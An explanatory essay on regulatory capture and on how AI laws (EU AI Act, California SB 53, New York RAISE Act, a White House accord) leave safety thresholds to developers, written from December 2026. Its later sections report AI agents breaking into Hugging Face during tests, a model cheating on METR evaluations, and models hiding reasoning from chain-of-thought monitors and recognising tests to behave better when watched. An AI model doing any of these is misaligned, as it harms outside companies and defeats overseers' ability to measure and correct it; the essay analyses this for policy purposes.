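Suppose a critic initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an agency is captured. Industry would support the agency's new rule 95 percent of the time if the agency is captured and 80 percent if it isn't, because complying is cheap. Learning that industry supports the rule should raise the critic's estimate only to 34 percent. Evidence that officials had copied an industry draft against their own engineers' advice would be much more informative. If the critic expects to find such evidence in 20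 percent of captured agencies and 2 percent of others, finding it should raise the estimate from 30 to 81 percent.

Stigler thought researchers should infer the purpose of a regulation from its effects. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss illustrate the problem with OSHA's cotton dust standard. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the standard once they had complied. He presumed they liked the rule because its cost kept new competitors out. But they may have had no reason to contest the rule again after buying the equipment.

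### What the rival explanations predict

A regulator may have several other reasons for leaving an industry alone. Each makes predictions that capture doesn't.

| Explanation | What it predicts that capture does not |
|---|---|
| Legal limits | The agency also refuses to use doubtful powers when industry wants it to, and it acts once the legislature gives it clear authority. |
| Real cost differences | The agency requires the safer method wherever it is cheap, even if firms object. |
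| Ignorance | Some of the agency's mistakes hurt the industry, and it corrects them when it gets better evidence. |
| Fear of litigation | The agency gives way to anyone likely to beat it in court, including environmental groups, and holds firm where its legal position is strong. |
| A change of government | Policy changes soon after an election, and it changes back when the other party wins. |

These explanations can overlap with capture. If an agency drops a rule because its lawyers expect to lose in court, it is responding to the law. But if it would probably win and gives up because an industry has threatened years of litigation, the threat may be a means of capture. An industry may also have helped elect the new government. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation that voters have endorsed is less likely to count as capture than deregulation that an agency begins on its own.

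They require a critic who alleges capture to define the public interest in terms that evidence could contradict, and to show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. The critic must also show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

This is a demanding standard. Carpenter and Moss think the American case that comes closest to meeting it is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines. By the time Stigler wrote, the board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Even in this case, they think the proof that the airlines caused the policy "remains elusive."

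### How coal producers gained from scrubbers

Industries can also capture rules that require expensive equipment. In *Clean coal/dirty air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler of Yale Law School made this charge against the rules for coal-fired power stations. In the book's subtitle, they call the result a "multibillion-dollar bail-out for high-sulfur coal producers."

In 1971 the EPA limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. A plant could meet this limit just by burning low-sulfur coal, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981). Much of that coal was in the West, so eastern mines with high-sulfur coal stood to lose customers. A plant could also burn high-sulfur coal and install a scrubber, which removes sulfur dioxide from the exhaust. If every new plant needed a scrubber anyway, eastern power companies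 would have little reason to pay for coal from the West.

Eastern coal producers therefore supported the most expensive way of cleaning the air. Environmental groups also supported it, because they wanted to protect regions where the air was still clean and they distrusted power companies, which had proposed building taller chimneys instead. This account comes from MIT's *Clean Coal/ Dirty Air/ Trading Filth (A)* (2011), a teaching case based largely on Ackerman and Hassler's work. Crandall, an economist at the Brookings Institution, also describes an alliance of high-sulfur coal producers, environmentalists and defenders of declining industries.

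In 1977 Congress required new plants to cut emissions by a percentage of what the untreated fuel would have produced. The committee that settled the final text listed "maximizing the use of locally available fuel" among the law's purposes, an economic rather than environmental aim. The EPA's 1979 rule kept the limit of 1.2 pounds but also required plants to remove 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide, or at least 70 percent if they emitted less than 0.6 pounds. The table applies the rule to three hypothetical plants, with amounts in pounds per million British thermal units.

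| Sulfur dioxide from the untreated coal | Treatment | Final emissions | Legal under the 1971 rule? | Legal under the 1979 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Scrubber removes 90 percent | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | None | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | Scrubber removes 70 percent | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |

A plant could legally emit 1 pound by burning dirty coal with a scrubber, but not by burning clean coal alone. Formally, this was still a performance standard, and Smith and Randle's *Comment on Beyond the New Deal*, a 1981 reply by an EPA official and a former colleague, emphasises that the rule named no technology. But according to the court, nobody disputed that meeting even the 70 percent minimum required a scrubber with the technology of the time.

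According to the Cato Institute's *The Clean Air Act*, Ackerman and Hassler argued that the rule would waste tens of billions of dollars and leave many populous areas with dirtier air than the alternatives would. Smith and Randle replied that most of this criticism applied to a 1978 proposal, which would have required 90 percent removal everywhere. They cited projections that the final rule would cut 1995 sulfur dioxide emissions by 14 percent compared with the 1971 rule, with reductions in every region. Smith had managed one of the EPA's studies of the rule, so he wasn't neutral. But if the projections were roughly right, the public gained something from the rule, and any capture was weak.

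It is fairer to compare the final rule with the best alternative. In early 1979 the EPA's planning office wanted to lower the limit to 0.55 pounds and let each plant choose its own mix of cleaner coal and scrubbing. The agency estimated from its modelling that this would be much cheaper than 90 percent scrubbing everywhere and would also produce less pollution. Smith and Randle say the final rule was about as cost-effective as the lower limit, within the model's margin of error, so the public may have lost little from the agency's choice.

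Eastern coal producers opposed the lower limit because plants burning the dirtiest coal couldn't have met it, even with scrubbers. Environmental Law Reporter (1981) describes how the National Coal Association took its concerns to the EPA and other officials, although a government working group had concluded that a lower limit would not seriously hurt the coal industry. The EPA kept the limit at 1.2 pounds.

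The record therefore shows that coal producers lobbied deliberately and got an outcome they wanted. It is less clear how much their lobbying contributed, because environmental groups and President Carter's energy plan also favoured scrubbers. Power companies, the regulated industry, had opposed compulsory scrubbers and had to pay for them. Carpenter and Moss allow for capture by interests other than the regulated industry, but a critic who alleges it should name the interest.

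### The verdict on refineries and table saws

A reasonable statement of the public interest is that a refinery should replace its hydrofluoric acid if the expected harm prevented exceeds the cost. By that measure, nobody can say with confidence that the EPA's policy is wrong, because the accident record can't show how likely a mass release is.

Trade associations petitioned against both the 2017 and 2024 rules, which is good evidence that industry tried to influence the policy. But the agency's response depended on who was president. The Biden administration rejected the petitions against the 2024 rule, and the Trump administration soon agreed to reconsider it. If the industry had controlled the agency's permanent staff, it would probably have done better under Biden. The change of government explains the timing more simply, though we can't tell from it how much the industry influenced the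 new administration.

Neither party has required refineries to give up the acid, which a change of government can't explain. Capture could explain it, but so could the cost of conversion and the risk of losing in court. The 2026 proposal gives the cost explanation some support, because it would still require a study of safer technology for new processes, where switching is cheapest. The EPA affirms that it has the power to require such studies, so a claim that it lacked even that power would be weak.

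Some of the proposal's arguments are poor, such as the inference that refineries without expensive accidents must be managing the risk well. The worst of them favour industry, so random mistakes are unlikely to explain them. But an administration that sincerely dislikes regulation would make errors in the same direction. To show capture, a critic would need to know what the EPA's engineers advised, who changed their advice, and what industry representatives had told that person beforehand.

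The case that policy departed from the public interest is stronger for table saws. The Consumer Product Safety Commission itself estimated that the rule's benefits would be well above its costs, at least if the newer blade guards don't work. Its acting chairman objected to a monopoly but didn't explain why a binding patent licence couldn't have solved the problem.

The evidence that industry caused the decision is weaker. Established toolmakers had opposed such a requirement, and the commission dropped the rule after President Trump removed its three Democratic members. But Acting Chairman Feldman was already challenging SawStop over its patents in 2023, under a Democratic president, so he may have agreed with SawStop's competitors without following their wishes.

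The capture argument can also be made against SawStop. Stigler expected firms to seek regulation that keeps competitors out, and SawStop spent two decades asking for a rule that would have left it with little competition at first. Neither SawStop's lobbying nor its competitors' opposition proves whether dropping the rule was right. To show that toolmakers captured the commission, a critic would need records of their contacts with Feldman's office and evidence that those contacts changed his decision.

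Neither decision meets Carpenter and Moss's standard. They acknowledge that the standard may lead people to miss real cases of capture, and it is hard for outsiders to apply because officials and companies hold most of the evidence.

### Remedies

People who think capture is inevitable often propose deregulation, which makes sense when a rule mainly protects established firms from competition. But if an industry has captured an agency to weaken its safety rules, abolishing those rules gives the industry more of what it wanted. Carpenter and Moss report that the contributors to their book examined agencies from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation and found that various checks had kept industry influence well short of full control. This suggests that reform can work, though the book gives no general estimate of how often.

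Independent technical staff make an agency less reliant on what companies tell it. In the scrubber case, the EPA's planners and White House economists both favoured a lower limit. They lost that argument, but late in the process the agency took up new research on a cheaper type of scrubber. According to Smith and Randle, the final rule was expected to save $34 billion in capital costs between 1983 and 2000 compared with the 1978 proposal. Good analysis apparently improved the rule without overcoming the political pressure. Analysis had less effect on the table saw rule, which the commission's leadership dropped even though its economists had published a favourable estimate.

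An agency could also bar its officials from working for regulated companies for some years after they leave. This would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would make recruitment harder. The US pipeline regulator already struggles to hire and keep technical experts, so a long ban without higher pay might leave it more dependent on the industry for expertise.

Another option, which Wagner proposes, is to appoint and pay expert advocates for people who can't afford to take part. She would also have courts defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups has taken part vigorously. She calls her reforms unconventional, and support for them comes mostly from reasoning about incentives. But the scrubber case suggests that electricity customers might need an advocate. Environmental groups had good lawyers, and they sided with the coal producers. Power companies put most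 of their effort into another part of the bill, so no major lobby spent much on examining whether universal scrubbing served Congress's aims. An advocate for customers could have examined that question.

Outside experts have sometimes made a difference by producing new measurements. A small non-profit group paid for the road tests that exposed Volkswagen's cheating, and makers of emission controls supplied the EPA with tests that carmakers had not run. An advocate who only adds more lengthy comments would make Wagner's problem worse.

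The easiest reform is to disclose contacts between officials and industry. After the comment period on the scrubber rule had closed, the EPA met with interest groups, Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia and the president, according to the Cato Institute. The Environmental Defense Fund claimed in court that improper contacts had led the EPA to set too weak a limit. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Costle*, the judges rejected the claim because the Clean Air Act requires the agency to record such contacts but doesn't ban them. Recording the contacts let critics examine them but didn't change the rule.

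Disclosure would be more useful if agencies also published their staff's recommendation as it stood before political appointees changed it. For the refinery proposal, a reader could then compare the engineers' draft, the list of meetings and the final text. This would only help if someone read the records. Officials might also respond by putting less in writing, and agencies would need an exception for security details and trade secrets. ProMarket has suggested scoring agency decisions against an accepted index of capture, but acknowledges that no such index exists yet and that unbiased auditors would be hard to find.

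## What AI laws require of developers and what they leave to them

Laws on advanced AI also rely on disclosure, but mostly by companies rather than regulators. They apply to frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of these laws require a developer to write and follow a safety framework, a document stating which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk.

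The developer therefore chooses its own safety methods, as it would under a performance standard. But it usually also decides how much risk is acceptable, which the regulator would decide under a performance standard.

### The EU's duties and its code of practice

Among developers of general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act imposes the strictest duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the models are capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these developers to test their models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and adequately protect their models and hardware against intruders.

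The duty to mitigate systemic risks is a general duty because it covers the whole problem and specifies neither a method nor a numerical target. The duty to keep out intruders looks more like a performance standard because it requires a result on one cause of harm, but it sets no criterion or test beyond the word "adequate".

A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the detail. The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive body, published the code's safety chapter in July 2025. A developer can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't must satisfy the Commission in another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it and Meta has not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

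The safety chapter is a management-based rule. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a signatory's framework should set risk tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that current models haven't reached, and include an estimate of when the developer might pass the highest tier. It must cover weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The signatory also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and uses them to decide whether to proceed with a model, according to the summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

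The code does limit the choice of method. Under it, developers will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. Section 111 of the US Clean Air Act is similar, but there the EPA identifies the best proven system and sets a numerical limit based on it. The code leaves the first judgement about what the state of the art is to the developer and doesn't translate it into a limit.

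### American state laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is also mainly management-based. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the law's requirements. A company must publish a safety framework if it has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and has annual revenue above $500 million. It must review the framework every year and, before releasing a new model, publish a report on its capabilities and safety tests. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The deadlines work like a design standard and are probably the easiest part of the law to enforce.

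SB 53 defines the harm it is meant to prevent, which includes killing or seriously injuring 50 or more people and causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law calls for "greater transparency in defining and assessing" risk thresholds, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but it doesn't set a maximum probability for such an event. A developer can therefore comply whether it accepts a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

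New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, likewise requires large developers to publish and implement a framework. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to Zhang and colleagues. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit requirement mandates an action, so it doesn't by itself determine how safe a model has to be.

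The federal government has chosen a voluntary arrangement. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the companies' executives as endorsing self-regulation over government oversight. These are the kind of measures a management-based rule would require, but a company can ignore the accord without breaking the law.

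| Regime | What the developer must do | Who picks the method | Who sets the acceptable risk | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Test models, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep models secure | The developer | The developer at first, though the Commission can disagree | The Commission's AI Office |
| EU code, safety chapter | Write a framework, apply it and decide whether to proceed | The developer, often with the state of the art as a minimum | The developer, subject to the Act | The AI Office |
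| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models and report incidents | The developer | The developer | The Attorney General, who can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish and follow a framework and report incidents | The developer | The developer | State authorities |
| White House accord | Nothing by law; the signatories promise internal controls, an auditor and a board committee | The company | The company | The company's auditor |

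A government can write more specific standards for AI. Zhang and colleagues report that a Chinese standard from 2025 covers 31 categories of risk and sets numerical thresholds for testing. But the standard is only recommended, and China's rules mainly concern matters such as banned content and discrimination. Officials can count how often a chatbot produces a banned answer, but they may have no past catastrophes to count.

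### One dangerous capability under two laws

Suppose two developers test whether their similar models help untrained people plan the production of a dangerous virus. In this invented example, 10 percent of volunteers complete the test tasks without a model and 30 percent do with either model, an increase of 20 percentage points. Developer A's framework treats an increase of more than 15 points as unacceptable without safeguards, while developer B's allows up to 40 points.

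Developer A must act before it releases its model. It could train the model to refuse dangerous questions, add a filter that blocks them, or sell access only to approved laboratories. If the filter reduces the increase to 14 points, A has met its own criterion. Developer B can release an equally dangerous model with no new safeguard and still follow its framework.

California could fine A for releasing the model without the promised safeguard. Because B kept its promise, the state would have a case against it only if B had broken another duty, for instance by lying about its test results. SB 53 also sets no minimum standard that the state could enforce if A raises its threshold to 40 points at its next yearly review.

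The EU code also lets each developer choose its threshold, but the Commission can still enforce the general duty in Article 55. It could argue that B had failed to mitigate a systemic risk, even if B's framework allowed it. The Act gives no figure, so the Commission would have to explain why 40 points was too many. It could also cite A's filter as evidence of the state of the art, so one careful developer can make it harder for others to defend weak safeguards.

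### What each regulator can order

*Article 93* gives the European Commission its main powers over these models. The Commission can ask a developer to "implement mitigation measures" if an official evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although these are called requests, *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a developer that refuses.

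The Act doesn't say whether the Commission can require a specific safeguard. "Mitigation measures" could mean a particular filter chosen by the Commission, or any measures that reduce the risk enough. Unlike the US chemical security law, Article 93 doesn't forbid the regulator to prescribe methods. But it does encourage the developer to propose commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. A court could read that as a sign that the developer should choose the safeguard.

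In practice the Commission may not need to settle the question. If it has good grounds to withdraw a model, it can tell the developer which changes would persuade it not to, and most companies would probably rather install a filter than lose the European market. But this works only if developers believe the threat, and they might not if thousands of businesses depend on the model. The Commission might hesitate to take it away from them, as the EPA would have hesitated to stop car production in 1975.

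Article 93 lets the Commission ask developers to take "appropriate measures to comply" with the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54, but not with the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. The Commission would therefore normally have to evaluate a model before using Article 93 to make its developer improve the safeguards. It could instead fine the developer for breaching Article 55 without evaluating the model, but it would still have to prove the breach.

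Evaluations need people who understand the models. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic risk as small. He cites a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. If the AI Office can evaluate only a few models a year, most developers' own judgements about acceptable risk will stand.

California's Attorney General has a narrower role. National Law Review lists penalties for failing to publish the required documents, making materially false statements about compliance or failing to report incidents. SB 53 also penalises a developer that violates its own framework. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but none of these penalties applies to carelessness as such. Under SB 53, the state can enforce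 disclosure and a developer's own promises, but it can't require a safer threshold.

The maximum fines also differ greatly. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. The EU allows up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. (Christoph gives a limit of 1 percent for withholding information, but Article 101 applies the 3 percent limit to that as well.)

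Suppose a developer with $20 billion in turnover could save $30 million by skipping a month of promised tests. A single $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to be caught. The maximum EU fine would be $600 million, so a 5 percent chance of paying it would cancel out the saving. Real fines may be well below the maximum, but damage to the developer's reputation would add to the cost of either fine.

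Government testing institutes cannot bind developers. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can test a model if the developer gives them access, and can recommend changes. The British government set up its institute in 2023 but, unlike the EU, did not regulate the development of frontier models (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). The government elected in 2024 promised to do so, but its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI.

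An institute like this can only advise, like the US cybersecurity agency that now gives free advice to chemical plants. It may know more about the danger than anyone else in government, but a developer can release the model despite its findings.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned safety, security and independent testing. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

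The EU's requests for information came after AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked outside companies during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the best-known victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 11, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the requests (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

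By late November the Commission had sent both companies more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor. In an open letter, campaigners and researchers urged the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market removal. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted officials to be able to check those claims. No fine or recall had been reported by early December.

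The Commission's authority over these incidents is in dispute. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach. Some argue that it doesn't apply to a model still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that it doesn't apply during tests but does once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

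The lawyers have a good textual argument that the Act's rules for general-purpose models don't cover unreleased ones. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a break-in is hard to describe as putting a product on the market. The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires developers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use, but that duty applies only to models that fit the definition. If the courts adopt the narrow reading, the Commission will have little power over a new model until the developer puts it on the market, even if the model's agents have already attacked someone.

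California's law applies earlier in one respect, because large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. But its definition of a critical incident counts a loss of control if it results in death or bodily injury, according to National Law Review's summary. A break-in that hurts nobody might not have to be reported unless it met another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls.

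California does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53. Developers may be complying, or the state may have no good way to find out when they aren't. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, one to create a framework for independent AI audits and one to set up a state register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. These could make violations easier to find, but auditors checking compliance with SB 53 would still have to use each developer's own threshold.

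### What graders find in the frameworks

If the law enforces a developer's own promises, the wording of those promises matters a great deal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The study came from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

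All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining how to measure them. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Some judged their risk relative to competitors, so the whole industry could become less careful without anyone breaking a promise. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

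There are reasons for some caution about these scores. The criteria come from a model framework that SaferAI's own researchers helped write, based on decades of risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field. They graded documents, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than on paper. Scoring also involved judgement, although they published their reasons for each score.

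A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies have already promised. A company that adopted the best practice of any of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. A legislature could therefore require much more while asking only for commitments that at least one developer has already put in writing. The study assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, so it doesn't prove that the best practices work.

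The vague wording also makes SB 53 harder to enforce. Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. A promise to "consider" pausing is much harder to break than a promise to pause if a model exceeds a stated test score. The law may therefore give developers a reason to write less specific frameworks. It can't explain the vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found, because they graded the frameworks before it took effect.

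The EU code is only a partial remedy. According to a document by METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, the code calls for a "high-level description" of a developer's safety processes and measures, which a signatory could give without committing itself to much. But the Commission can ask follow-up questions, and a vague framework protects a developer less in the EU because the developer still has to meet the general duty in Article 55.

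### Developers' influence on the laws

Rules that let companies decide how much risk is acceptable favour those companies. But to establish regulatory capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would have to show that the industry deliberately moved policy away from the public interest.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about industry influence on US AI policy. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. Agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy came up in 13. The study records what the experts suspected. It doesn't show that companies changed any particular law, and most of the laws in the table came later.

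The history of safety frameworks is consistent with agenda-setting. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and legislators then passed laws requiring the same kind of document. Companies that already had one would have had to change little to comply with such a law, which may help explain why Anthropic backed SB 53. But legislators may have copied the frameworks because nobody had a better model, and a new regulator with few experts has good reason to start with what companies already do.

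The strongest evidence of industry influence comes from California. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which included third-party audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it because of objections from the tech industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's successor to his own bill, left out the audits, a change in the direction the industry wanted.

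The rest of the case for capture is weaker. Newsom also convened a group of experts, which according to Anthropic recommended a policy of "trust but verify". Anthropic argues that SB 53 follows this advice by requiring disclosure instead of prescribing technical measures. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the experts' advice is a plausible alternative to capture as an explanation. Developers also disagreed about the bill, which Anthropic supported and OpenAI raised concerns about. In February 2026 Wiener predicted that audits might return under California's next governor, but Newsom himself signed the two audit bills seven months later, which would be surprising if developers had strongly captured his office. Nobody has shown that compulsory audits in 2024 would have been worth their cost, when few people were qualified to carry them out.

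The EU code changed in a similar direction during drafting. The third draft, in March 2025, removed key performance indicators and gave developers more room in how they achieved the code's aims, according to LexisNexis (2025). It also asked developers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk. These changes suited developers, but that is weak evidence of capture. A critic would need to compare the changes with what the companies had requested and find out whether the drafters had reasons of their own, such as doubt that anyone could choose sensible indicators for such a new technology.

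The White House accord suits the companies even better, and their executives publicly endorsed it. But an administration that already opposed strict regulation would have been glad to sign it without any lobbying. In December 2025, Trump had issued an executive order discouraging state AI laws, though Zhang and colleagues point out that overriding those laws would generally take an act of Congress. The companies tried to influence policy in Washington and California, but the evidence doesn't yet show how much their efforts changed the laws.

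## Does the case for leaving methods to firms hold for AI?

Even if AI developers shaped these laws, the laws may be right to let them choose their own safety methods. Whether they are right depends on the five premises behind the general preference for performance standards, which are about firms' knowledge, differences in cost, innovation, measurement and timely correction. AI developers know the most about their models, and their methods change quickly. But nobody can yet measure a frontier model's safety well, and correction may come too late for the worst failures.

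### What developers know

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, while regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Both assumptions seem right. Much of what is known about a new AI model stays inside the company that trained it, whereas an engineer can learn how alkylation works from a textbook without visiting a particular refinery.

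Even specialist outside testers depend on the developer. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided access to the model and its unedited written reasoning. Because this involved sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post reporting the results (METR, 2026).

Developers can still misjudge their own risks. Before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It widened the monitoring afterwards.

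Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Developers' expertise is therefore a good reason to let them propose safety methods, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether those methods are good enough.

### Whether the best method varies

The cost argument for flexibility is weaker in AI than in the chemical industry, because regulation would probably cover so few firms. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects it to focus on five to ten very large companies, each training a frontier model only once or twice a year. A regulator with good staff could study each company separately, which the EPA could hardly do for 11,500 facilities.

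But costs also vary within a company. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors, though this varies widely by type of work. Suppose a developer spends $500 million a year on such work, so monitoring all of it costs $100 million. If half of the work is harmless enough for a simpler check that adds 2 percent, the total falls to $55 million. A rule that required the full system everywhere would waste $45 million a year, although without such a rule the regulator would need a way to confirm that the half given the simpler check is harmless.

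### How quickly methods change

Many AI models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Developers use other software to search this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, reported that models had little control over what they wrote there. That was reassuring, because a lack of control makes it hard for a model to hide a plan.

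Eight months later, the outlook was worse. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) examined two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it does write. Better initial training and some design changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks, could improve the second, as could training on text from other models. Both measures are imperfect, but together they suggest that more capable models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

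If Congress had passed a law in spring 2026 requiring developers to monitor their models' written reasoning, developers could have complied fully while the monitoring caught less every year. An agency rule would have had the same problem until the agency amended it. This supports leaving that method out of the law, or at least allowing substitutes.

Developers who are free to innovate may still invest too little in safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives several reasons: safety research has large upfront costs, competitors benefit from the results, and companies are racing for market share. A technology-forcing rule could in principle correct this, but only if the regulator could tell whether a developer had met the target.

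### Tests that would have to work as law

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in these tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up, and its measured time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating. The table uses METR's estimates, as R&D World reported them, and adds a hypothetical law that imposes extra duties on models with a time horizon above 24 hours.

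| Treatment of attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | Above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | No |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 | Probably |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Yes |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Cheating was one problem, and another was the small number of long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so a few results can change a high estimate substantially.

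An agency could write METR's usual scoring rule into its regulation, and every model would then fall clearly on one side of the limit. But a developer facing expensive duties could challenge the choice of rule in court, and the agency would struggle to show that it gave the most accurate answer. The test might still be acceptable for deciding which models need closer inspection, but it would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe because it measures what a model can do, not how it will behave.

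Tests of behaviour have a different weakness, which is that the model may recognise them. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, awareness of being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one experimental training run. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks but never in a test it recognises. The rate that a tester would measure is

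5 percent × (1 − share of tests the model recognises)

If the model recognised 2 percent of its tests, the tester would find misbehaviour in 4.9 percent of them, and if it recognised 20.6 percent, in about 4 percent. Both figures are close to the 5 percent rate in actual use. But if the model recognised more than 80 percent of its tests, it would meet a legal limit of 1 percent while still misbehaving 5 percent of the time in use.

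This is a pessimistic assumption, because a model that recognises a test may not behave differently, but the model may also recognise more tests than it mentions. Volkswagen cheated deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so a ban on "defeat devices" would not solve the problem.

AI tests have one big advantage over accident records, because a developer can run a model on thousands of tasks in a day, while nobody can run forty refineries for another thousand years to see how often they fail. If a model fails in one task out of 10,000, a tester who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure, but one who runs 30,000 has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. The results apply to real use only if the tasks resemble it, including the unusual situations in which a failure would do the most harm.

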